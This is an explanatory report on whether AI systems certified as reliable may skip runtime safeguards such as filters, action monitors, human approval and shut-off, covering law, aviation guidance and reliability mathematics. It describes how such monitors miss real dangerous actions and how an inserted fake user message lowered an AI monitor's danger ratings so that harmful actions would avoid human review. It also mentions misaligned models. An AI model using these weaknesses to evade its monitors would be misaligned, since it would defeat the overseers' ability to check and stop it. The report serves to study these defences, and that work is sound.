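# Whether certified high-reliability AI systems may be exempted from runtime safeguards

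## What would it mean to exempt a certified AI system from a runtime safeguard?

A runtime safeguard is anything outside an AI system's core function that checks, limits, stops or replaces the system's behaviour while it is in use. Examples include a filter that screens a chatbot's answers and a person who must approve a payment before it goes out. Developers often combine several safeguards. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through software tools, describes a typical combination of narrow permissions, isolated test runs, content filters and human approval for irreversible actions. Engineers call this defence in depth, meaning that no single failure should be enough to cause an accident.

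Safeguards take time and money, and they sometimes block work that was fine. As a system improves, it leaves fewer failures to catch while these drawbacks stay roughly the same, so its operator eventually asks whether the safeguard could be removed. Certification, a finding by an authorized body that a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions of use, gives that request a formal basis. An exemption is permission to remove or weaken a safeguard that comparable systems must have, or to apply it only to a sample of cases. Whether a certificate of high reliability should ever earn a system an exemption is a new question for AI, though other fields have faced it for some time.

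### The main kinds of safeguard

Input and output filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair for Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The developers trained both filters on written rules about chemical weapons, and the filters block requests and answers that break those rules.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines an action monitor as a program that inspects a proposed action and blocks it, rewrites it or escalates it before it executes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has one in its "auto mode", where a second model judges each potentially harmful command before it runs (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). That model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision.

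With human approval, the system pauses until a person agrees. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that use some form of approval, including Claude Code, where an "always allow" option lets users approve many actions with one decision. Approval can offer little protection. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were presumably harmless, but the figure is also consistent with people clicking without reading. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes approval from oversight. An overseer watches a running system and can step in without deciding every case, while someone who approves every case without scrutiny is part of the decision process but isn't overseeing it.

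Limiting an agent's permissions removes an option entirely. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent without email permission cannot send email, while an agent instructed never to email customer data is only less likely to do so. The missing permission is a safeguard in the sense used above, whereas the instruction is an attempt to make the agent itself behave better. But an agent allowed to both read a database and send email can leak the data, and access rules cannot distinguish harmful uses of that combination from harmless ones.

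Fallback controllers replace the system's behaviour with something simpler and safer. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9g over Arizona, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the case to introduce a general design in which a monitor watches a primary controller and a backup takes over when the monitor detects danger. The primary controller in the F-16 was the pilot, but the design works the same way when it is a neural network.

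Shut-off stops the system altogether. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes how Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it. The Act's duties for these systems begin to apply in December 2027. Auto mode stops the agent automatically after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and hands over to the user. If no user is there, the process ends.

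### An AI clerk

Suppose an AI clerk decides one million refund requests a year. Each request is a demand, meaning an occasion on which the system must act correctly. If the clerk's failure rate is 1 wrong approval per 10,000 requests, it wrongly approves about 100 requests a year.

A safeguard reviews each decision before the money moves. In tests it stops 95% of wrong approvals, so its miss rate, the share of failures it lets through, is 5%. It also wrongly blocks 0.5% of correct decisions. Nearly all of the million decisions are correct, so this comes to about 5,000 false alarms a year. If the test figures hold in use, about 5 wrong approvals a year get past the safeguard, compared with 100 without it. Whether preventing those 95 wrong approvals is worth 5,000 false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

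The figures are invented but plausible. Anthropic reports that auto mode's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The clerk's miss rate is the more generous assumption. Auto mode's monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions that an agent had really attempted. The 17% is rough because the sample is so small, but it is a reason to keep the words "in tests" attached to the clerk's 95%.

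### What a certificate covers

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operation and documented evidence. A useful certificate has matching parts: a requirement, a set of operating conditions (the inputs, users, environment and software version the certificate covers) and a level of confidence. The clerk's certificate might read "no more than 1 wrong approval in 10,000, on refund requests under €500 from existing customers, software version 3.2, 95% confidence". Similarly, the certificate for an aircraft design includes its operating limitations, under *Type certificate* in the US Code of Federal Regulations.

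The clerk's failure rate is separate from the confidence level, which describes how well the evidence supports that rate. After the same batch of tests, an assessor might be 95% confident that the clerk fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, but far less confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000. In safety-critical industries, developers usually set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

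"Highly reliable" also needs a scale. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) associates weak assurance with failure rates around 1 in 1,000, modest assurance with around 1 in a million, and strong assurance with around 1 in a billion, the level airliners need for catastrophic failures. The paper calls these allocations speculative because the right level depends on how many systems are running and what harm they can do. On that scale the clerk falls between weak and modest, which might please an office manager but is far below what an aviation regulator would accept for flying an airliner.

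The operating conditions may include the safeguard itself. If the assessors tested the clerk with its safeguard switched on, and counted only the wrong approvals that got past both, their finding applies only to the two together. An operator who removes the safeguard is running a system that nobody certified. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that evidence of an AI drafting good messages for a clinician to review does not establish that it can safely give advice on its own. An exemption therefore needs evidence about the system without the safeguard in question.

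### Reliability is not safety

A reliable system rarely fails to do what its designers specified. A safe system rarely causes harm. The two come apart in both directions.

Safety depends on how a system's components work together as well as on how reliable each one is. Bloomfield and Rushby list Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software among accidents that arose, wholly or partly, from unexpected interactions among components that were working correctly. A system can also be safe despite an unreliable component. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasts in aviation. Forecasts are often wrong, but real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, so a wrong forecast seldom leads to an accident.

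Defining failure more broadly could help close the gap. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* says the definition should include privacy breaches and unauthorized actions as well as wrong answers, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the severity of failures one dimension of reliability. But somebody still has to think of a harm before writing it into the definition. Suppose the clerk's specification is to approve any refund with a valid receipt, and a fraud ring starts buying other people's receipts. The clerk approves every claim as specified, so the company loses money while the measured failure rate stays the same.

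A safeguard that rechecks receipts against the same rule would not have helped, because the flawed rule would make the clerk and the safeguard fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A safeguard that looks for odd patterns of payment might well have caught the ring. So a certificate can show that the clerk seldom makes the errors the assessors counted, but the safeguard may still be the only protection against harms they did not count.

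*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts it as a success when a system recognises that its evidence is incomplete and passes the case to a human reviewer. That scoring seems right, but a system that scores well because it hands over the hard cases cannot then be exempted from human review of those cases.

### Four forms of exemption

The simplest form of exemption is to remove the safeguard. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Those users chose the mode themselves, with no certificate involved, but a full exemption would have the same effect.

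An operator might instead check only a sample. For the clerk, a random 10% sample would stop roughly 10 of the 100 wrong approvals. Random sampling is therefore poor protection, though it gives early warning if the failure rate starts to climb. Choosing the sample by risk can protect better. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by Nuro, a self-driving technology company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. The protection then depends on the small model classifying actions correctly, since no person reviews those it classes as routine.

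A weaker check still reviews every case, but less thoroughly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version of Claude's filters in which a first check that uses little compute covers all traffic and passes only about 5.5% of it to a fuller one. The combination resisted attack better than the other versions in the comparison and refused 0.05% of traffic, so checking most cases lightly does not necessarily reduce overall protection. Auto mode, by contrast, gave up some protection to reduce false alarms. Its quick first stage, which leans towards blocking, had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions. Adding a more careful second check of whatever the first stage flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

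Finally, an operator can substitute another protection. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would replace approval prompts as the default for several groups of Claude Code users. In its supporting study, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's monitor caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers were also in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so engineers working on a real project may catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But the gap is large enough to be reasonable evidence that the monitor protects better than users who approve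 prompts in a hurry.

That study measured the monitor against the humans. It did not ask whether the agent had become reliable enough to need neither.

### Three grounds for an exemption

An operator can request any of these exemptions by arguing that the system is reliable, that the possible harm is small, or that the user is trusted. Each argument requires different evidence.

An agent can be exempted from a runtime safeguard for reasons that don't depend on how often it makes mistakes. One reason is that the action can do little harm. Auto mode lets an agent read files without calling the monitor because reading changes nothing, and lets it edit files inside the user's project because the user can review the edits through version control. Another reason is trust in the user. Someone who clicks "always allow" approves a whole class of future actions on their own authority, and a company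 might extend a similar privilege to its senior engineers.

In the clerk's case, the ground for exemption is certified reliability, which is the hardest of these claims to establish because it rests on the behaviour of the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "assurance credit" for the amount by which evidence about the AI component is allowed to reduce the protection required around it. A designer can give the component no credit and rely on the surrounding guards, give it full credit, or choose a point in between. An exemption for reliability would require a good deal of credit. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the low end for current AI, arguing that developers arrive at its inner workings by experiment and cannot understand them well enough to justify strong confidence.

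Engineers who build runtime safeguards recognize some grounds for going without one. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safeguard adds parts that can fail and openings for attackers, and they advise against using one where ordinary testing gives adequate confidence in a simple controller, or where the primary controller can be exhaustively verified. Few would describe a large AI model as simple, and exhaustive verification is a demanding standard. The remaining questions are whether an exemption on grounds of reliability is ever right, what evidence it would need, and what aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other safety-critical fields have learned from handling the same request.

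## Do current AI rules allow such an exemption?

None of the main AI rules in the EU, Illinois or California lets a company drop a required safeguard merely because a certifier has found its AI system reliable. Many companies need no exemption, though, because they aren't required to have the safeguard. Whether a rule applies usually depends on the job the AI does and the harm it could cause, not on its record. European aviation guidance comes closest to an exception, since good evidence about a learned component can reduce the extra protection that engineers must build around it.

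### Which systems the EU regulates most strictly

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI for use in eight sensitive areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The second covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a toy or medical device, or that affects the safety of one, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Under a July 2026 amendment, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for products.

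On the product route, the duties apply only if the product needs outside assessment. Its manufacturer may then have to satisfy the AI Act as well as pass that assessment.

The AI clerk probably would not qualify as high-risk by either route. Shop refunds are not a sensitive area, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not count purely financial loss among the dangers that make an AI component relevant to safety. Under the AI Act, the company could therefore switch off the clerk's safeguard, whether the clerk's failure rate was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. If a city used the same software to decide who receives housing benefit, the software would be working in a sensitive area, and the duties would apply even at a failure rate of 1 in a million.

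Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in one of the sensitive areas isn't classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. This exception covers an AI that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, prepares material for an assessment, or spots departures from earlier decisions without replacing the human judgement. Software that sorted the city's benefit applications by type might qualify, but software that decided them could not, however rarely it erred, because the exception is meant for AI that plays only a small part in the decision. An AI that profiles people, by using their data to evaluate or predict things about them, always remains high-risk. So a company can't use Article 6(3) to remove a human reviewer, and if it removes one, it might lose an exception it already had.

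### Can a failure be too rare to count?

The Commission's draft guidelines on products define an AI as a safety component if its job is to protect people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. They add that failure must be more than a theoretical possibility. A manufacturer whose system had run for a billion hours without an accident might argue that its failure was only a theoretical possibility.

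The Commission's own examples make this argument hard to sustain, because they concern the consequences of a failure and give no figure for how often one may happen. For example, an AI that tunes the burner in a household gas appliance to save fuel is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion, even though saving fuel isn't a safety function. An AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, since its failure could at worst leave people cold or raise their bills. The Commission's online service desk treats lift doors and lane assistance in the same way, because a malfunction could injure someone even if the developer only wanted an efficient lift or a pleasant drive.

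The burner example suggests another way to avoid the duties. The manufacturer could fit an independent shut-off that cuts the gas before carbon monoxide can build up, whatever the AI does. It could then argue that the AI is no longer a safety component because its failure no longer endangers anyone. This is an inference from a draft, and the Commission might not accept it. If the inference is right, the manufacturer would avoid the duties by adding a safeguard, whereas a company seeking an exemption wants to operate without one.

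Replacing an old safeguard with an AI one can also bring new duties. The Commission counts supervising another safety system as a safety function, and gives the example of a camera system that detects a person near an industrial robot and makes the robot slow down or stop. If the machine needs outside assessment, the camera system is itself high-risk. A factory that replaced a simple light barrier with this system because it considered the camera more reliable would therefore face more regulation.

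### Human oversight of high-risk systems

Once a system is high-risk, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must manage its risks, keep logs and document how it works. Two further duties matter most for an exemption. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't need a backup if they can make the system robust in another way.

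Article 14 is also flexible, because it requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a provider with strong evidence of a low failure rate could reasonably argue for lighter oversight. For example, one person might monitor a hundred decisions at a time instead of reading each one. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision, so a provider may be able to design the system for this kind of monitoring from the start.

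A system's autonomy is itself a reason for more oversight, so a provider that removes the human reviewer strengthens the case for some other control. Proportionality can reduce the duty of oversight but not remove it. Someone must still be able to intervene or stop the system, and the Act sets no failure rate below which that requirement ceases to apply.

Article 14 contains one explicit waiver, which does not depend on reliability. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempted if this rule is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A private company using face recognition cannot get this waiver, however accurate its system is.

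Certification under the Act takes the form of a conformity assessment, which establishes that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including effective oversight. A system with no means of oversight should fail the assessment, so a provider can hardly use a pass as grounds for removing the oversight afterwards. The assessment is also less independent than the word "certified" suggests, because the provider carries it out itself for most systems in the sensitive areas. After a pass, the provider must still monitor the system throughout its lifetime and report serious incidents to the authorities, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains.

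### Aviation gives credit for evidence

The AI Act covers aircraft only indirectly, through aviation law. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) has considered more carefully than most regulators how far evidence about an AI component can be relied on. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* has four building blocks. In the first three, an applicant analyses what the AI is for and what could go wrong, gathers evidence about its data and training, and works out how people will use it. The fourth, safety risk mitigation, deals with the remaining uncertainty.

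Some risk usually remains, because engineers cannot trace a neural network's behaviour back to written requirements as they can with conventional flight software. The applicant therefore assesses how well the evidence and the available explanations cover the learned component. If too much risk remains, the applicant adds a layer of protection, such as a monitor with a fallback controller. The applicant can also consider experience from earlier use when deciding how much protection to add.

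This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance credit. In principle, an applicant could produce enough evidence to need no extra layer. The applicant would still have to meet the ordinary rules of aircraft design, such as the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, because the credit applies only to the layer that makes up for gaps in the applicant's evidence about the learning.

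The guidance is also limited to AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. EASA presents it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. An applicant who wanted to fly an AI with no human involved would find little in it to rely on.

EASA is now turning the approach into formal rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that on 10 November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists safety risk mitigation and human oversight among the proposal's elements. It also quotes EASA as classifying AI by its "level of authority", and the assurance required would depend on both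 that level and the AI's effect on safety. An applicant would presumably need more evidence as the AI took over more from the pilot. A second proposal is meant to link these general specifications to the existing rules for aircraft and other parts of aviation.

### General-purpose models and their developers

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which relaxes some requirements for "similarly safe or safer models". A developer compares its new model with an earlier one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. If the new model scores no higher on tests of the relevant dangerous capability, and nothing else about it suggests a greater risk, the developer may go without independent outside evaluators for that risk.

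This relaxes the duty to evaluate but not the safeguards on the released model, so it is not the exemption in question. The comparison also includes the protections around the two models. A developer that removed the filters from its new model would therefore struggle to call it similarly safe, even if the model itself had not changed.

Developers also set their own safeguards, which mostly depend on what a model could help someone do and who is using it. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use its full cyber functions. In both cases the underlying model is the same, so its reliability cannot explain why some users face fewer restrictions.

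Better reliability would be a weak argument for removing these filters. They exist to stop people from using the model to do harm. A model that carries out long tasks without mistakes is also more useful to an attacker, so a strong test result may be a reason to keep the filters.

Reliability matters more when the concern is the model's own conduct. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, listed several claims that OpenAI might support with evidence to show that it had controlled the risk from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim was that the model follows instructions reliably even in unfamiliar settings, and another was that monitoring catches unsafe actions before they do damage. Listing these together suggests that reliable behaviour could partly substitute for monitoring. But OpenAI set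 no failure rate at which monitoring could be removed, and no outside body certifies the behaviour.

### What an audit earns in Illinois and California

US states have let a few AI systems work without a human check, as in Utah's prescription pilot and permits for driverless cars. Their newest laws on advanced models rely instead on audits, which might seem a natural basis for an exemption.

Illinois has the strictest of these laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first to require independent audits of developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable kind. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year.

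Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, lists any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. This has little to do with failure rates, so a developer could pass the audit even if its model made frequent mistakes, provided its paperwork and procedures were in order. A clean report does not remove any duties, and the next audit is still due a year later.

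One section of the Illinois law lets a developer comply to the extent that it follows a federal law or guidance document that state officials have designated. The federal requirements for incident reports and independent audits must be at least roughly as strict as the Illinois ones, and a developer that breaks them also violates the Illinois law. This option replaces one set of obligations with another, regardless of how well the developer's model behaves.

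A developer in Illinois has a simpler way to retire a safeguard. The law doesn't prescribe any particular filter or monitor. The developer describes in its own framework how it will reduce catastrophic risks. If it doesn't follow that framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If it decided that a monitor was no longer worth having, it could change the framework and publish its justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the state to approve the change first. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk, so its justification would need some substance, but it could cite the system's reliability without any certificate.

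Removing human oversight would be more difficult, because the developer would have to assess and plan for more possible disasters. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model might commit with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

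California came closer to rewarding certification but later dropped the idea. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that it began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models under the state Attorney General's supervision. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, a developer whose model was certified at the time would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning the court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

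The presumption would not have permitted developers to remove a safeguard, but it might have made removal cheaper by reducing their risk from lawsuits, as long as the certifying body accepted the change. Supporters of such a presumption could answer that certification gives developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny they would otherwise avoid. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how demanding the certifiers are.

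The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, under which a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to use one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. So a developer that had removed a filter could show the court a favourable audit, but the injured person's lawyers could still argue that a careful company would have kept the filter.

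Lawmakers dropped another idea that might have suited highly reliable systems. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier version of the bill that let auditors assess a system against an "advanced safety standard" as well as check that it complied with the law. A certificate of exceptional reliability would have fitted in that higher tier. The signed version has no such tier, and it states that the law does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system.

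A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a developer has the controls it needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a responsible role in the audited work within the past year. Their reports must describe what the auditors did not assess and where the evidence had gaps. An audit under these rules gives the audited company no legal protection. The list of gaps would help a regulator decide on an exemption, but neither California law gives any regulator the power to grant one.

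## What does a safeguard add to a system that is already reliable?

As a system improves, its safeguard prevents less harm for much the same cost, so below some failure rate the safeguard costs more than it saves. For an AI that approves small refunds, that rate may be around 1 in 10,000. For one whose mistakes cost $10 million each, it may be about 2 in a billion. Both figures depend on how many of the system's own failures the safeguard would catch, which developers seldom know well.

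### Who would give credit for reliability?

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues for placing very little trust in the AI model itself, since nobody fully understands how such models work. It calls on governments to "mandate architectural resilience" through design features such as external monitoring, fail-safe mechanisms and partitions that stop a fault from spreading. Despite the word "mandate", the proposal would let governments either require or encourage these features, particularly in high-risk applications.

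In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby call the rival view the "trustworthiness" perspective. Its supporters give credit for evidence about the AI itself, such as careful training, built-in guardrails and test results. Bloomfield and Rushby don't dismiss this view, partly because a guard often needs AI too. A self-driving car's guard has to locate pedestrians, which is difficult without machine learning. A guard without AI can still brake when it detects an obstacle, but its reactions are crude.

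Even a system with a good test record may have a huge number of very rare faults that cause serious failures. Koopman, a critic of how developers assess self-driving cars, gives an example of two systems that each fail about once in a million demands. The first has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen all of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's. Repairing every fault they have seen would therefore barely improve the second system.

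The numbers are hypothetical, though Bloomfield and Rushby think real AI failures look more like the second system's. A supporter of the trustworthiness view could reply that both systems fail only once in a million demands, which may be good enough. Safeguards could also miss rare faults if they are filters designed around known failures.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", which would tie an agent's freedom to evidence. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given set of tools in a given environment. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who makes most of the decisions to an observer who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

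This doesn't justify dropping human approval, because the evidence mainly concerns how the agent involves its user. The developer has to show, for example, that the agent consults the user before it acts. The proposed test also takes performance into account by finding the least help the agent needs to reach a chosen score. An agent that reaches the score alone is rated level 5, the highest. That rating doesn't establish that the agent should work alone, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

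In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) rejects exemptions based on a score. Under the proposed "Runtime Assurance Contract", an agent must pass every applicable mandatory check before taking a consequential action. Low confidence in the agent may reduce its freedom, but "high confidence does not waive independent checks". For example, an agent preparing a medication order would have to refresh an out-of-date medication list and then wait for a qualified clinician, however accurate the agent had been.

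Zabolotnii compared this approach, in which every check must pass, with a simpler rule that adds up weighted warning signs and blocks an action when the total reaches a threshold. In 174 constructed cases of a coding agent trying to write a file, the simpler rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. It matched the mandatory checks only after it was tuned in hindsight so that any single warning blocked an action. But on new cases that another company's AI model had written blind, the mandatory checks themselves let through 35 of 79 bad actions, because no check looked for the problem. All the cases were synthetic, so these results don't estimate performance in real use, but they show that requiring every check to pass offers little protection when the right check is missing.

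### How often will both fail?

A failure gets through only if the safeguard misses it. The joint failure rate is therefore the system's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures that the safeguard misses. The AI clerk makes 1 mistake in 10,000 requests, or 100 per million. If its safeguard misses 5% of these, the same rate as in tests, 5 mistakes per million requests go uncaught. If it misses half of them, the number rises to 50.

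The two miss rates can differ because testers often measure the safeguard on invented mistakes. The clerk's real mistakes tend to involve cases that would also fool a checker, such as a well-forged receipt. Claude Code's monitor, for example, missed a larger share of real dangerous actions than of artificial ones.

A safeguard can lose value faster than the system improves. Suppose a new version of the clerk makes only 1 mistake in 100,000 requests because its developers have fixed the obvious errors that the safeguard used to catch easily. If the safeguard misses half of the remaining errors, 5 per million still get through, as before, but it now prevents only 5 wrong approvals a year instead of 95. An operator who relies on the safeguard's old miss rate will overestimate the protection.

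Long before modern AI, software engineers found in experiments that different programs for the same job did not fail independently, even when developers had written them separately, because some inputs are harder than others for any program. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews these experiments.

When the same requests are hard for two checkers, both can fail together much more often than if their errors were independent. If each checker errs on 1 request in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both err on 1 request in a million. But suppose that 1% of requests are hard, and that each checker independently gets 10% of those wrong and none of the rest. Each still errs on 1 request in 1,000 overall, but both err on 1% × 10% × 10% of requests, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the independent figure.

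In general, the joint failure rate is pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB), where pA and pB are the two components' overall failure rates, and θA and θB are their chances of failing on a particular input. The covariance measures how far the inputs that are hard for one component are also hard for the other. In the example, it accounts for 99% of the joint failure rate.

The second checker still helps, since a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is ten times better than 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby make this point against people who took the experiments as evidence that diverse designs are useless. But an assessor can't multiply the two failure rates and certify the result. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testing can't establish very low rates of joint failure either. Showing that two components almost never fail together takes about as many tests as showing that one component almost never fails.

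### Common causes

Common-cause failures happen even in carefully engineered machines. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one in better working order was supposed to control the pumps, but a fault prevented that computer from sending its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

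Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea about how to tell whether a fuel computer is working properly. They suspect that the designers suppressed the separate alarm to avoid false warnings. If so, this attempt to reduce false warnings helped disable the safeguard.

An AI system and its safeguard can fail for the same reason. If a self-driving car's safety monitor uses the same model of the road as the driving software, neither will detect a pedestrian missing from that model. Misleading text can also cause both to fail. Zabolotnii describes a research system in which an AI monitor rated each action for danger and held anything rated 3 out of 10 or higher for a human decision. When the researchers inserted a fake user message, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3, so the action would have gone ahead without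 human review.

A monitor can also depend on the system's own description of what it sees. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for an AI that detects pedestrians for a simulated car. The monitor enforced one rule. If the AI classified an object within 30 metres as a pedestrian, it must detect that object with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the AI failed 31 times without warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the AI had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule did not apply.

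The monitor's miss rate was about 6%, which is good for a small program. But the researchers defined failure largely by the rule the monitor enforced, so its miss rate on real roads could be much higher.

### A safeguard simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found one case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. The case comes from work on Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a component like the second "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs.

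Perfection is a permanent property of the backup, so a software failure on one demand does not change the probability that the backup is perfect. Both can fail on a demand only if the software fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the software does. The joint failure rate is then at most pA × pB, with no covariance term, where pA is the software's failure rate on a random demand and pB is now the probability that the backup is imperfect.

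The bound depends on demanding assumptions. Each system must be able to make the reactor safe alone, and the two must share very little machinery. "Perfect" must refer to the right safety requirements, since a system that perfectly meets the wrong ones can still lead to an accident. Assessors must also allow for causes that would make both systems fail, which Littlewood and Rushby do by adding a probability, C. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software fails, a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is imperfect and a C of 1 in 100,000, they arrive at about 2 failures in 100,000 demands, one-fiftieth the rate for the software alone.

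Half of that total comes from C, so making the software ten times more reliable would only reduce the total from 2 to 1.1 in 100,000. C also limits how reliable an assessor can consider an AI without a safeguard, because a mistake in the shared requirements would make the AI fail with or without one. An assessor who puts the chance of such a mistake at 1 in 100,000 can't consistently accept that the AI alone fails only once in a million demands.

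Most AI safeguards do not qualify for this bound. A filter with a measured miss rate of several per cent, for example, is known to be imperfect. A simple rule might qualify, such as a few lines of code that stop the clerk from refunding more than the customer paid, because engineers could check the code exhaustively or prove it correct. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a conventional navigation system that keeps an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" component, but ordinary AI filters are far from quasi-perfect too. The best evidence is therefore available for safeguards against harms that are simple to define, which does not include forged receipts.

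### When does a safeguard cost more than it saves?

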